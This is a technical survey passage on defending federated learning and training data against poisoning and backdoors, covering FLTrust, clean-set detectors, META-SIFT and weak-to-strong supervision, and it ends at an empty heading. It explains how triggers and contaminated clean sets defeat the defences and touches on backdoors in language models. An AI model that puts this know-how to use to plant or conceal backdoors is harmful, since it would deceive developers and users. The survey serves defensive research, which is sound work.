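Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far FLTrust can end up from *w*\*, the best possible model. If *wᵗ* is the model after *t* rounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖*wᵗ* − *w*\*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)*ᵗ* ‖*w*⁰ − *w*\*‖ + 12αΔ/ρ,

where α is the learning rate and ρ measures the speed of progress. The first term shrinks with every round if ρ is between 0 and 1. The second is an error floor, which more training cannot lower. It depends on

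Δ = σ √(2/|*D*₀|) · √( *d* ln 6 + ln(3/δ) ),

where |*D*₀| is the number of root examples, *d* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and σ measures how much the training signal varies between examples. The floor therefore grows roughly with the square root of *d*/|*D*₀|.

For a model with 100,000 parameters and 100 root examples, Δ is about 60σ. Reducing it to σ would take about 360,000 root examples, or 3.6 for every parameter. The network in the digit experiments had more than 100,000 parameters, so the theorem guaranteed almost nothing there, even though the method reached 5% error. The value of ρ also falls when root examples are scarce. If it drops below zero, the theorem no longer guarantees that training converges.

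The theorem's assumptions don't fit the experiments either. It requires the model's error to be bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. It also requires the root dataset and every client's data to come from the same distribution, but MNIST-0.5 deliberately gives the clients data from different distributions.

The bound covers any number of malicious clients, even all of them, so it can't depend on honest clients. A server that trained on its root dataset alone would satisfy the same bound, so the theorem can't explain why using the clients cut the error from 21% to 5%. The evidence for FLTrust is how it has performed against the attacks people have tried, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

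Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, prove convergence for a related method without assuming a bowl-shaped loss function. They instead assume that honest clients' updates agree, on the whole, with the direction computed from the root dataset. The proof therefore depends on the root dataset being representative, which the server cannot check without knowing which clients are honest.

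### Who makes the root dataset

The server cannot use the clients' data, so someone has to collect the root examples separately. For example, Cao and colleagues write that Google has its employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. For digit recognition, they suggest hiring people to label some digits. Xiao and colleagues suggest using data that an institution already owns, and samples that people consent to provide and someone verifies by hand. They also suggest auditing the set periodically to remove duplicates and suspicious examples and to check the labels. They use 3,000 examples by default and describe this as consistent with FLTrust, though the FLTrust experiments used 100 by default and never more than 500.

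Google's employees can vouch for what they typed, but they probably don't write like most Gboard users. An honest client whose owner writes in an unusual dialect may send an update that points away from the employees' update. FLTrust would give that update a trust score of zero, as it did client B's in the example.

Xiao and colleagues object to this clipping and propose mixing each client's update with the server's instead. They first rescale the client's update to the length of the server's. The larger the angle between the two, the larger the server's share of the mixture. With their parameter *c* at 0.5, a moderate setting, client A's update becomes (0.82, 0.54), client C's becomes (0.68, 0.64), and client B's becomes (1, 0), a copy of the server update. The average is (0.83, 0.39).

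The unusual clients A and C still have some influence, but the combined update is now much closer to the server's than FLTrust's (0.71, 0.69) was. Any bias in the root dataset passes directly into the model. Cao and colleagues had found that giving the server's update too much weight could be disastrous under attack, although they tested this within their own rule.

Cao and colleagues admit that FLTrust may fail altogether if the root dataset is poisoned, which they say could happen if the examples come from the internet or an insider tampers with them. They answer that a company can afford to have its own employees make and label 100 examples. This avoids poisoned data from the internet, but an insider could still tamper with the examples. Some backdoor defences fail if even one example in 100 is bad.

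### A root dataset left over from earlier training

Developers now often train a model centrally first and use federated learning only to adapt it to data they can't collect. *Federated Art Chase*, from October 2026, tested FLTrust in this situation. The model recognised simple sketches, and ten clients adapted only its last layer, which had 12,810 parameters. Obtaining the server's 1,000 root images took almost no extra work, because the developer had kept them from the first stage of training. The clients' drawings were harder than the root images, since the experimenters had picked ones that were difficult for the model.

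Malicious clients added a small white pattern to a fifth of their training images and labelled those images "donut". After 50 rounds, the backdoor worked on this share of test images:

| Malicious clients | FedAvg | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust barely reduced accuracy on normal images. But with five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was still rising, from 3.0% after 40 rounds to 4.0% after 50, so FLTrust may only have slowed the attack.

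No client received a trust score of zero. Most of a malicious client's images were clean, so its update mostly agreed with the server's. Honest clients averaged scores of about 0.4 and malicious ones between 0.16 and 0.29. With five malicious clients, these scores reduced their combined weight from 50% under FedAvg to 27%. The backdoor's success fell much further, which suggests that rescaling also mattered.

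The last row of the table follows from FLTrust's final step, which divides by the total trust. A low score therefore reduces a client's influence only if other clients have higher scores. When all ten clients are malicious, the division cancels out their low scores, and the combined update can be nearly as large as the server's. Shrinking the whole step when total trust is low would reduce this update, but it would also slow down training whenever honest clients had unusual data.

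### FoggyTrust and separate root datasets for different groups

If clients differ too much for one root dataset to represent them all, the server could divide them into groups and give each group its own. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) gives the example of a keyboard model for English speakers in the United States, where people in Wisconsin may write much like each other but differently from people in Alabama. In FoggyTrust, each group of similar clients has an intermediate server, called a fog node, with its own root dataset. The fog node runs FLTrust within its group and sends the combined update to the central server, which averages the groups' updates or combines them by another standard method.

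Cao and colleagues had also suggested a "hierarchical root of trust", but theirs would divide one root dataset into parts that deserve more or less trust and give the more trusted parts more influence. In FoggyTrust, all the root datasets have equal standing and differ only in which clients they represent.

Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 clients into ten groups of ten according to the class that was most common in their data, and gave each group 100 root images with the same imbalance. A fifth of the clients were malicious. These were the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging between the groups:

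| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 54% |
| Label flipping | 53% | 50% |
| Attack designed against Krum | 32% | 48% |
| Attack designed against trimmed mean | 33% | 52% |
| Backdoor | 50% | 52% |

The gains against the two attacks designed to defeat robust rules were large. On the easier MNIST and Fashion-MNIST datasets, the differences between the methods were mostly small.

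However, FoggyTrust did worse than FLTrust against label flipping, in which malicious clients train normally but with wrong labels. So did two variants that combine the groups' updates in more elaborate ways. Rassou and Gonzalez point out that training on wrong labels produces updates that look plausible and are consistent with each other, and that a fog node has only ten clients to compare, which leaves less room for error. Small groups can also concentrate the attackers. If 20 malicious clients are scattered at random over ten groups of ten, the chance that they make up at least half of some group is about one in four.

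The comparison has two weaknesses. First, FoggyTrust had 1,000 root images in total, while FLTrust had 100. When Rassou and Gonzalez split 100 images among the ten groups instead, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96% to 79%. So each group needs a full-sized root dataset, and the work of checking examples grows with the number of groups. Second, Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce FLTrust's published performance on CIFAR-10. They got 53% accuracy without an attack, while Cao and colleagues had reported 82% (an 18% error rate). They suspect an undisclosed starting point or some extra processing of the images. It isn't clear that FoggyTrust's advantage would hold in a better-trained model.

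They also tried a more realistic task, identifying animals in photos from automatic cameras in an African semi-desert, savanna and grassland, with one group of clients for each landscape. Plain averaging did best in all three tests, two of which included an attack. Under the attack designed against trimmed mean, FLTrust's accuracy dropped from 64% to 43% and FoggyTrust's from 65% to 60%. Even within one landscape, the photos varied with weather, time of day and camera position, so a group's root dataset did not represent the group well. Training lasted only 200 rounds, compared with 1,500 for CIFAR-10, and plain averaging might have suffered more in a longer run.

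### Synthetic root data

A single server often can't feasibly collect enough real examples, according to *GuardFed* (2025), which generates more from a few. GuardFed works with tables of data, such as one row per person. It learns how the values in each column are distributed and how the columns are correlated, then produces as many artificial rows as needed. This makes the root dataset larger but adds no new observations. If the original rows leave out some kind of person or contain a wrong label, the artificial ones will probably have the same problem.

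Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, used synthetic images instead of real root data. Their clients held handwritten letters and digits in 45 classes. For the server, they made 900 images by printing each character in a cursive computer font at four sizes and five angles. Many classes included both capital and small letters, but the server had only one or the other. A model trained on the server's images alone recognised about 22% of the handwritten characters.

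The method uses the root data in more ways than FLTrust does. In each round, the server scores every update by how much it should improve the model on the synthetic images, and discards the lower-scoring half. It combines the rest using a robust rule, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to those updates), and limits the size of the result. Then it trains the model a little on the synthetic images.

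With 60% of the clients malicious, the geometric median alone reached 4% accuracy on the handwritten characters. Adding the filter and the server's own training raised this to 80%, compared with 86% without an attack. The server needed both, as filtering without training on the synthetic images reduced accuracy from 83% to 71% when 30% of the clients were malicious. This was probably because the filter also removed honest updates that the median could have used.

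On CIFAR-10, the server had 900 real photos from a different collection, which had no frogs, one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. With 60% malicious clients, the full method reached at most 54% accuracy, compared with 74% with no attack and no root data.

Mai and colleagues also tried a filter closer to FLTrust's, which rejected any update pointing away from the server's. With some settings, training got stuck. The model settled at a point that suited the synthetic images, and the server then rejected every sampled client's update. In one case this reduced accuracy from 86% to 61% with no malicious clients. The filter that always keeps half the updates can't get stuck this way.

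The malicious clients in these experiments reversed their updates or trained on shifted labels. None of them adapted to the server's filter, so the results cannot be compared with FLTrust's results under the adaptive attack.

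## Backdoor defences and the clean set they assume

A developer who buys a dataset or collects it from the web can look at every example, unlike the server in FLTrust, which never sees its clients' data. But poisoned examples may look ordinary, and the dataset may contain millions of examples. Many methods for finding the poisoned ones therefore start from a *clean set*, a trusted set whose examples contain no trigger.

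Suppose an attacker adds a small white square to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and labels them all "dog". A model trained on this data learns to label an image "dog" if it has the features of a dog or contains a white square. The developer doesn't know whether anyone has attacked, what the trigger is or which class it leads to. But the clean set shows what ordinary images look like, so the developer can search for training images whose labels the model has learned from something other than their ordinary features.

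### Confusion training

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, used a clean set to damage a model on purpose. Their method, confusion training, has four steps:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset, so that it learns the backdoor along with everything else.
2. Keep training it on suspect images mixed with clean images that have random wrong labels. The clean images count for more, and their labels change every time so that the model can't memorise them.
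3. Discard the suspect images that the model now fits worst, and repeat step 2 with the rest. The share of poison rises with each round.
4. Work out which class the attacker was probably targeting, and flag the images in it whose labels the model still predicts.

The wrong labels destroy the connection between a dog's features and the label "dog". But no clean image contains a white square, so nothing in step 2 contradicts the connection between the square and "dog". The final model misclassifies most ordinary images but still gives most poisoned ones the attacker's label.

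A model guessing at random among ten labels would match a clean image's label a tenth of the time. The method lowers this rate by never drawing the true label in step 2. The clean set has to be free of triggers, but it doesn't need human labels, because the model from step 1 already recognises ordinary images well enough to label them.

With 2,000 clean images, Qi and colleagues caught at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. With 250, they still caught at least 84%, but the false-positive rate rose as high as 21%. Even without an attack, the method discarded 12.5% of the data. A smaller clean set covers less of the variety in ordinary images, so the model retains more of its ordinary knowledge after step 2. Losing clean images did little harm here, as models retrained on the remaining images were still more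 than 91% accurate, compared with about 94% without the defence.

The method's success also depends on the model. Two of the four network designs tested often failed, apparently because they were harder to train under these conditions. Attacks that tied the backdoor more closely to ordinary features were also harder to detect. The method caught 87% of poisoned images in an attack where each class had its own target, so that a triggered image from class 1 should be classified as class 2, and so on. It caught 84% when the trigger was a rotation of the whole image, which adds nothing foreign to it.

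### Subtracting what clean images can explain

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer detector, compares suspect images with the clean set. It first trains a model on the suspect data and records the model's internal features for each image as a long list of numbers. For each suspect image, it finds the weighted average of the features of clean images with the same label that comes closest to the suspect image's features, then subtracts that average from them. The remainder is the part of the features that the clean images could not reproduce.

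Suppose there are only two features, and the clean set has two dogs, at (2, 0) and (6, 0). Their weighted averages are the points on the line between them.

| Image labelled "dog" | Features | Closest average of clean dogs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (3, 0.2) | (3, 0) | (0, 0.2) |
| Unusual dog | (9, 0) | (6, 0) | (3, 0) |
| First poisoned image | (4, 3) | (4, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Second poisoned image | (5, 3) | (5, 0) | (0, 3) |

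The unusual dog's remainder is as large as those of the poisoned images, because two clean dogs don't cover all the ways a dog can look. Size alone is therefore a poor test for poisoning. Unlike the unusual dog's remainder, those of the two poisoned images share a direction, because the same trigger shifted both images.

SCR estimates the strongest shared shift in each class and examines a class further only if its shift is far above the median for all classes. Within such a class, it scores each image by how far its remainder extends in the shared direction. It sets the threshold using the scores that clean images get when each is reconstructed from the others.

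With 30 clean images per class, SCR caught at least 98% of the poisoned images in all 30 combinations of attack and dataset. It averaged above 99.7% on each of the three datasets, while the best of eight rival detectors averaged 86%, 69% and 87%. Its false-positive rate averaged 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5% on the other two datasets. SCR removed nothing from unpoisoned data.

Removing or simplifying any part of the method made it less accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the catch rate fell from 99.8% to 44% when SCR subtracted the plain average of the clean images instead of a separate average for each suspect image. It fell to 25% when SCR scored images only by the size of the remainder. Without the comparison between classes, SCR caught as much poison as before but also flagged 47% to 63% of clean images.

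That last result shows a weakness in the threshold. Yang and colleagues set it so that about 1% of clean images should exceed it. But SCR picks the direction in which the suspect images deviate most, even if by accident, without using the clean set, so suspect images score higher than one would predict from the clean set. The overall false-positive rate hides this because SCR leaves most classes untouched. If all the false alarms on CIFAR-10 fall in the target class, an overall rate of 2.0% means SCR discards about a fifth of that class's clean images. After retraining, accuracy on the target class was two to four percentage points lower than with exactly the poisoned images removed.

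Thirty images per class comes to 300 images for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. For each of the last two datasets, that is 6% of the training data. The catch rate fell with much smaller sets and improved little with larger ones.

SCR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class. If every class were a target, as in the attack that turned class 1 into class 2, every class would have a shift and perhaps none would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

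Their comparison also casts doubt on confusion training. Given 300 clean images from CIFAR-10, it caught none of the poisoned images in two of twelve attacks. One was Adap-Blend, which blends a faint pattern into the image and was designed to evade detectors. Qi and colleagues had caught 93% of Adap-Blend's images with only 250 clean ones, so the size of the clean set can't explain the failure. The attack settings or the tuning may have differed. The method may also have chosen the wrong target class in step 4 and searched the wrong images, which would explain a catch rate of exactly zero.

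### What one bad image can do

Both detectors depend on the clean set being free of triggers. Suppose the first poisoned image in the table, at (4, 3), had been included among the clean dogs. SCR could then reproduce that image with a remainder of zero, and other images with the same trigger would also leave smaller remainders. The poisoned image would also raise the threshold, which is a risk for any alarm threshold set on trusted data.

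If the clean set contained a triggered image, confusion training would give it a random label other than the one the backdoored model predicts. The backdoored model predicts "dog", so the image would teach the model that a white square does not mean "dog". This would weaken the connection the detector relies on.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) deliberately contaminated the clean sets of five other defences and measured the damage. Two detect poisoned images or backdoored models, two repair a backdoored model, and one trains a model on data with many wrong labels.

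| Defence | Clean set | Measure | Result with a pure set | Bad examples added | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 images | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 1,000 images | AUC for detecting backdoored models | 99.9% | 10 | 62.8% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 images | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 8 | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 images | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 30 | 62.7% |
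| MW-Net | 100 images | Model accuracy | 91.2% | 20 | 81.8% |

AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. Attack success is the share of triggered test images to which the model assigns the attacker's label. Without any repair, it was 97.4%.

The figure of less than 1% contamination that Han and colleagues repeat comes from the abstract of *META-SIFT*, but the table shows a wider range. Only I-BAU's figure is below 1%. The figure is exactly 1% for the frequency detector and MNTD, 3% for Neural Cleanse, and 20% for MW-Net, which still achieved much higher accuracy than the 70% of a model trained with no defence.

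### Why some defences are more sensitive

I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both reconstruct a likely trigger, add it to some of the clean images while keeping the correct labels, and train the model on the result so that it learns that the trigger doesn't determine the label. A poisoned image in the clean set has the opposite effect. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to I-BAU adding the trigger to fewer images, which means a few poisoned ones are enough to outweigh them.

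The other differences probably have similar causes. The frequency detector looks for traces of tampering in an image's fine patterns, and it learns from the clean set what an untampered image looks like. If one of the set's 100 examples contains the attacker's trigger, the detector can learn to treat the trigger as normal. Because every poisoned image contains the same trigger, the detector can then miss all of them.

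MNTD uses the clean set to train 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the clean set contains poisoned examples, some or all of the supposedly clean models may have the attacker's backdoor. The classifier then learns to treat that backdoor as normal.

MW-Net uses its trusted set to decide how much weight to give each training example. The 20 bad examples in this test had random wrong labels, not a trigger, so they pushed the model in different directions and partly cancelled each other out. An attacker who chose 20 labels that pushed the model in the same direction would presumably do more damage.

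The effect doesn't grow smoothly with the number of bad images. In a separate test, the frequency detector used 100 images drawn at random from data with 5% poison, so about five should have been bad. It caught 45% of the poisoned images, compared with 89% when the set was pure. With one bad image in the earlier test, it caught only 3.11%. Which image gets in may matter as much as how many do, so 3.11% may not be typical for a set with one bad image.

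### A larger sample is less likely to be pure

If a fraction *p* of the source is poisoned, the chance that *n* random examples are all clean is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With 1% poison and 100 examples, it is 37%.

| Poison in the source | 100 examples all clean | 300 all clean | 1,000 all clean | 2,000 all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 14% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% | less than 1 in 100 million |

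Both detectors above improve with more examples, as long as the examples are clean. If the examples come from an untrusted source, a larger set is more likely to contain at least one that is poisoned. But the average share of poisoned examples stays the same, so the harm depends on whether a defence is sensitive to that share or to the presence of any poisoned examples at all.

For example, 1,000 images drawn at random from data with 1% poison will contain ten poisoned ones on average, the number that spoiled MNTD. The chance of drawing at least eight, the number that spoiled I-BAU, is about 78%. The chance of drawing at least 30, the number used against Neural Cleanse in the table, is less than one in a million, though ten would probably still do Neural Cleanse some harm.

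Balancing the sample across classes doesn't help keep poisoned images out. An attack with one target class concentrates its poisoned images in that class, so 1% of CIFAR-10 can be 10% of the images in one class. A random sample of 30 images from that class, the number SCR uses, has only a 4% chance of being entirely clean.

These figures don't apply if the clean examples come from somewhere the attacker can't reach. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers take and label their own photographs, or use trustworthy sources. Photographs that developers take themselves may be free of poison but unrepresentative. If a developer photographs only the dogs in one neighbourhood, confusion training may leave the model still able to classify other dogs, and so flag photographs of them as poisoned. Drawing the clean set from the suspect data avoids this mismatch, but the set may then contain poison.

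### Can people pick out the clean examples?

An obvious remedy is to draw candidates from the suspect data and have someone check them. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies to do this. They prepared 16 versions of a 1,000-image sample from CIFAR-10 and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each version. Three annotators inspected each version, looking at every image with its label and deciding whether it was clean.

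The annotators were good at noticing wrong labels. They caught 92% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, and 89% when the attacker had changed both images and labels. But they missed more than 86% when the labels were correct and only the pixels had been altered. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. Someone who rejected 9% of all images at random would have missed 91% of the poisoned ones, so the annotators did little better than chance when the labels were correct.

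One can combine these rates with the sampling calculation. If people miss a share *m* of the poisoned images and reject a share *f* of the clean ones, the share of poison among the images they accept is

*pm* / ( *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) ).

For a source with 1% poison, this gives:

| Inspection and type of attack | Poison among accepted images | 100 accepted images all clean | 1,000 all clean |
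|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Inspected, labels changed | 0.09% | 91% | 40% |
| Inspected, labels and images changed | 0.12% | 89% | 30% |
| Inspected, only images changed | 0.95% | 39% | 0.007% |

Inspection is well worth the money for catching wrong labels, at least in a set of 100, but with altered pixels it only raises the chance of a set with no bad images from 37% to 39%. The calculation assumes that people spot bad images as reliably when 1% are bad as when 10% are, which may be optimistic. On the other hand, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people might notice more in larger pictures, though the study didn't test this.

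Automated tools were no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues tested five tools that rank images by how abnormal they look, and used the least abnormal images from each class as the clean set. No tool worked against every attack, and many selections contained more poisoned images than a random draw would have.

The worst result came from a tool that uses the trained model to estimate what a typical member of each class looks like, then selects the images closest to that estimate. Against Narcissus, an attack that alters pixels but leaves labels correct, all 100 images it selected from the target class were poisoned, although only 10% of the class was. The model had presumably learned to treat the trigger as the strongest sign of the class, so the poisoned images ranked as the most typical.

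### META-SIFT's two-way split

Zeng and colleagues then built their own tool, META-SIFT. It searches for the split of the suspect data that makes a model trained on one part perform as badly as possible on the other.

In the example with white squares, suppose the training part contains only clean images. The model has not been trained on any squares, so when it is tested on a cat with a square and the label "dog", it predicts "cat" and its error is large. If some of the poisoned images move to the training part, the model learns to associate the square with "dog" and predicts the labels of the remaining poisoned images with little error. The error is therefore largest when all the poisoned images are in the test part.

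META-SIFT assumes that poison shifts the distribution of the data, so that what a model learns from clean examples doesn't carry over to poisoned ones. But the size of the error isn't enough to identify the clean part, because a model trained only on poisoned images would also do badly on clean ones. The two equal clusters of measurements posed the same difficulty. META-SIFT therefore also assumes that most examples in each class are clean, and looks for a training part that contains at least half the data.

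Trying every division is impossible because 50,000 images can be split in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. META-SIFT instead gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, starting near 1, and lowers the weights of images that fit badly with the rest. It does this five times with different random choices, scoring randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. It then averages the weights and takes the highest-weighted images from each class.

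On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images META-SIFT selected were all clean in each of twelve attacks, even when the attacker had poisoned 40% of the target class or of the whole dataset. The results were equally good on traffic signs, faces and three small subsets of ImageNet. With a set chosen by META-SIFT, I-BAU, the repair method that eight bad images had spoiled, reduced attack success to 11%, slightly better than with a random clean set. With a set drawn at random from the poisoned data, attack success was 97%, almost the same as with no defence.

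When half the images were poisoned, the assumption of a clean majority failed and the selections were no longer pure, containing 24% to 63% as much poison as a random selection. Purity also fell when the tool had to select more images. On the traffic signs, it could find about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had only flipped labels, but under Narcissus purity began to fall after about 2,000. Even 2,000 is more than most defences need.

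An attacker who knows about META-SIFT could try to make poisoned images harder to distinguish from clean ones. Zeng and colleagues simulated this by adding noise that made the poisoned images easy for a model trained on clean data to predict, or that gave them high weights from an earlier run. META-SIFT still chose 1,000 clean images every time. But the noise also ruined some of the attacks. Narcissus's success rate fell from 100% to less than 10%, so keeping its images out no longer mattered much. The attack with a simple patch is a more convincing test because it still worked about 90% of the time.

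### Defences that need no clean set

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists limited access to trusted clean data among the practical constraints on defenders. Some researchers have responded by dropping the clean set, but they then have to trust something else.

The defence in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on a trusted public model, CLIP. CLIP was trained on a huge number of captioned images and can judge how well a label fits a picture without any training on the task. The method gives each training image two scores. The first is high when CLIP gives the label a low probability, which suggests that someone has changed the label. The second is very low when a model trained briefly on the suspect data gives the label a very high probability,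 which suggests that this model has learned a shortcut, such as a trigger on a correctly labelled image.

The method treats the images with the most extreme scores as poisoned and about 70% of the data as clean, leaving the rest in neither group. It then trains the suspect model further on the clean group, trains it to unlearn the labels of the poisoned group, and uses CLIP's predictions to guide it towards better ones. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced average attack success from 97.2% to 0.2%.

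The two groups don't have to be perfect, because several parts of the method work together. Further training on the clean group alone left attack success at 86%. Adding the unlearning step reduced it to 54%, and then adding CLIP's guidance reduced it to 0.1% in that test. Images wrongly placed in the poisoned group do less harm than they would in a clean set, because CLIP gives the model a reasonable answer for them.

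The defence needs CLIP to do clearly better than guessing on the task. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's output until it was right on only 11.6% of CIFAR-100 images, and the defence still kept attack success at 5% or less. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so 11.6% is more than ten times as good as guessing. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten classes, CLIP was right on 13.4% of images, which is hardly better than guessing, and one attack worked 100% of the time. Two other attacks on SVHN mostly failed, because the defence could still detect them with its second score.

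They also tested what happens when CLIP itself has a backdoor. Even when it had the same trigger and target as the suspect data, attack success after the defence was only 0.1%. This result is reassuring for a simple patch, which the second score can detect without CLIP's help, but less so for a subtle trigger that only CLIP would have caught. The defence saves its user from collecting a clean set, but its root of trust is the data used to train their version of CLIP, about two billion images and captions from the web that nobody could have checked one by one.

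Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mellivora Capensis* that a backdoor trigger dominates a model's prediction so strongly that slightly disturbing an image changes the prediction less when the image is poisoned than when it is clean. Their method, MeCa, uses this difference to pick out a few training images that appear clean, makes the model unlearn them, and trains it again on the rest. The resulting model, much like the one in confusion training, recognises poisoned images well and others poorly. MeCa treats the images this model gets wrong as clean and trains a new model on them. It then relabels the poisoned images and uses them for additional training. Pu and colleagues report an average attack success close to zero against eight attacks, three of them designed to evade defences.

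The key assumption behind MeCa, the defence by Pu and colleagues, is almost the reverse of one in META-SIFT, which favours images that keep high weights when it crops, rotates or blurs them. Pu and colleagues also cite a defence that identifies poisoned images by their greater sensitivity to transformations. Both assumptions can be true, because MeCa uses disturbances calculated to mislead the model, and a trigger might survive those but not ordinary cropping or blurring. But this means the assumption holds only for certain triggers and disturbances, and an attacker can choose the trigger.

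### From images to language models

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that sort images into classes. Zeng and colleagues leave other kinds of task to future work. Qi and colleagues also tested malware detection, using a dataset of 600,000 descriptions of computer programs. Confusion training caught more than 99% of the poisoned examples and flagged 3% of the clean ones. This suggests that the approach can work outside images, at least when the model chooses from a short list of labels. A model that marks customers' messages as "fraud" or "harmless" also chooses from such a list.

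Confusion training and SCR are harder to apply to models that write text. Training examples for these models often pair a prompt with an answer of any length, and many different answers can be right, so confusion training has no short list of labels from which to draw a wrong one. SCR compares images within a class and then compares the classes, but prompts and answers have no classes unless someone defines them.

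The CLIP-guided defence is easier to adapt to language models. A trusted language model could measure how surprising each answer is, given its prompt, and a developer could inspect the most surprising ones. But as the failure on SVHN suggests, a trusted model that knows little about a subject probably can't tell a poisoned answer from a correct one that is new to it. The trusted model may also have learned from the same web pages as the suspect model, in which case poison in those pages could affect both.

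A detector can instead examine the finished model, recording its normal behaviour on prompts assumed to be clean. The same sampling calculation applies. If 0.1% of the prompts in a company's logs contain the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 37% chance of being entirely clean. Inspecting the prompts may not help much, since a trigger can be an ordinary phrase that no reader would find suspicious. If the sample does contain the trigger, the detector could learn to accept the triggered behaviour as normal, as MNTD probably did with its contaminated models.

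Cleaning the training data also does not remove a backdoor that was in the model before training began. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks on image models in which someone tampers with a published model and the backdoor passes to models built from it. Such tampering may leave no trace in any dataset that the later developers can inspect. Many developers of language models also start from a model that someone else has published. A pure clean set can help them show that their own data is safe, but the downloaded model needs a separate check.

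## Weak-to-strong training with a limited supply of correct labels

Many labels are wrong because the person or model that made them wasn't capable enough, rather than because an attacker poisoned them. The company's older fraud model, for example, may miss subtle frauds that a newer model could recognise. The company might still train the newer model on the older one's labels, because it has a million of them and only 300 that the investigators have checked. Researchers call cheap, error-prone labels like these weak labels.

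People may end up supervising models more capable than they are. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which only works if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no rater could reliably judge whether the code is safe to run. The OpenAI team studied this problem by using a weak model in place of the human rater.

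### How much of the gap a student closes

Their experiment has four steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling for the student.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

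PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher answers 70% of the test questions correctly, the student 82% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has covered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling model, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

In almost every test, the student did better than its teacher. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when the teacher was nearly as large as the student. The worst results came from the task closest to real training, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. On that task, PGR was usually about 0.1.

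A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot from earlier training on text, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to perform. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that the teacher and student may have learned different things, which would explain how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy.

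But training also rewards the student for copying the teacher's mistakes, and with unlimited data it should end up copying all of them, for a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data.

Mixing the student's own prediction into the training target reduced the copying. Suppose the teacher gives a message a 30% chance of being fraud and the student gives it 90%. The method rounds the student's prediction up to 100% and, for the largest students, gives it three quarters of the weight. The target becomes 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%, so training still favors the student's answer over the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the two models were close in size, it had little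 effect or did some harm. The cut-off for rounding also assumed that the two classes were equally common, so for something as rare as fraud a developer would first need to estimate the right proportion.

Two other results suggest what a small stock of correct labels could add. In one, the team stopped training when the student's accuracy on correct labels peaked. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using weak labels to choose when to stop. The team called this cheating because their setup assumes that the student has no correct labels. A company with 300 checked messages could do it legitimately, but would probably gain less, because the team chose the stopping point on the same test questions they used to measure accuracy.

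In the other experiment, they trained a student on weak labels and then used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to its internal features. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier without the weak-label stage and 82% for training the whole model on correct labels. Training on the weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the student's features, even though many of those labels were wrong.

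### Spending a fixed budget

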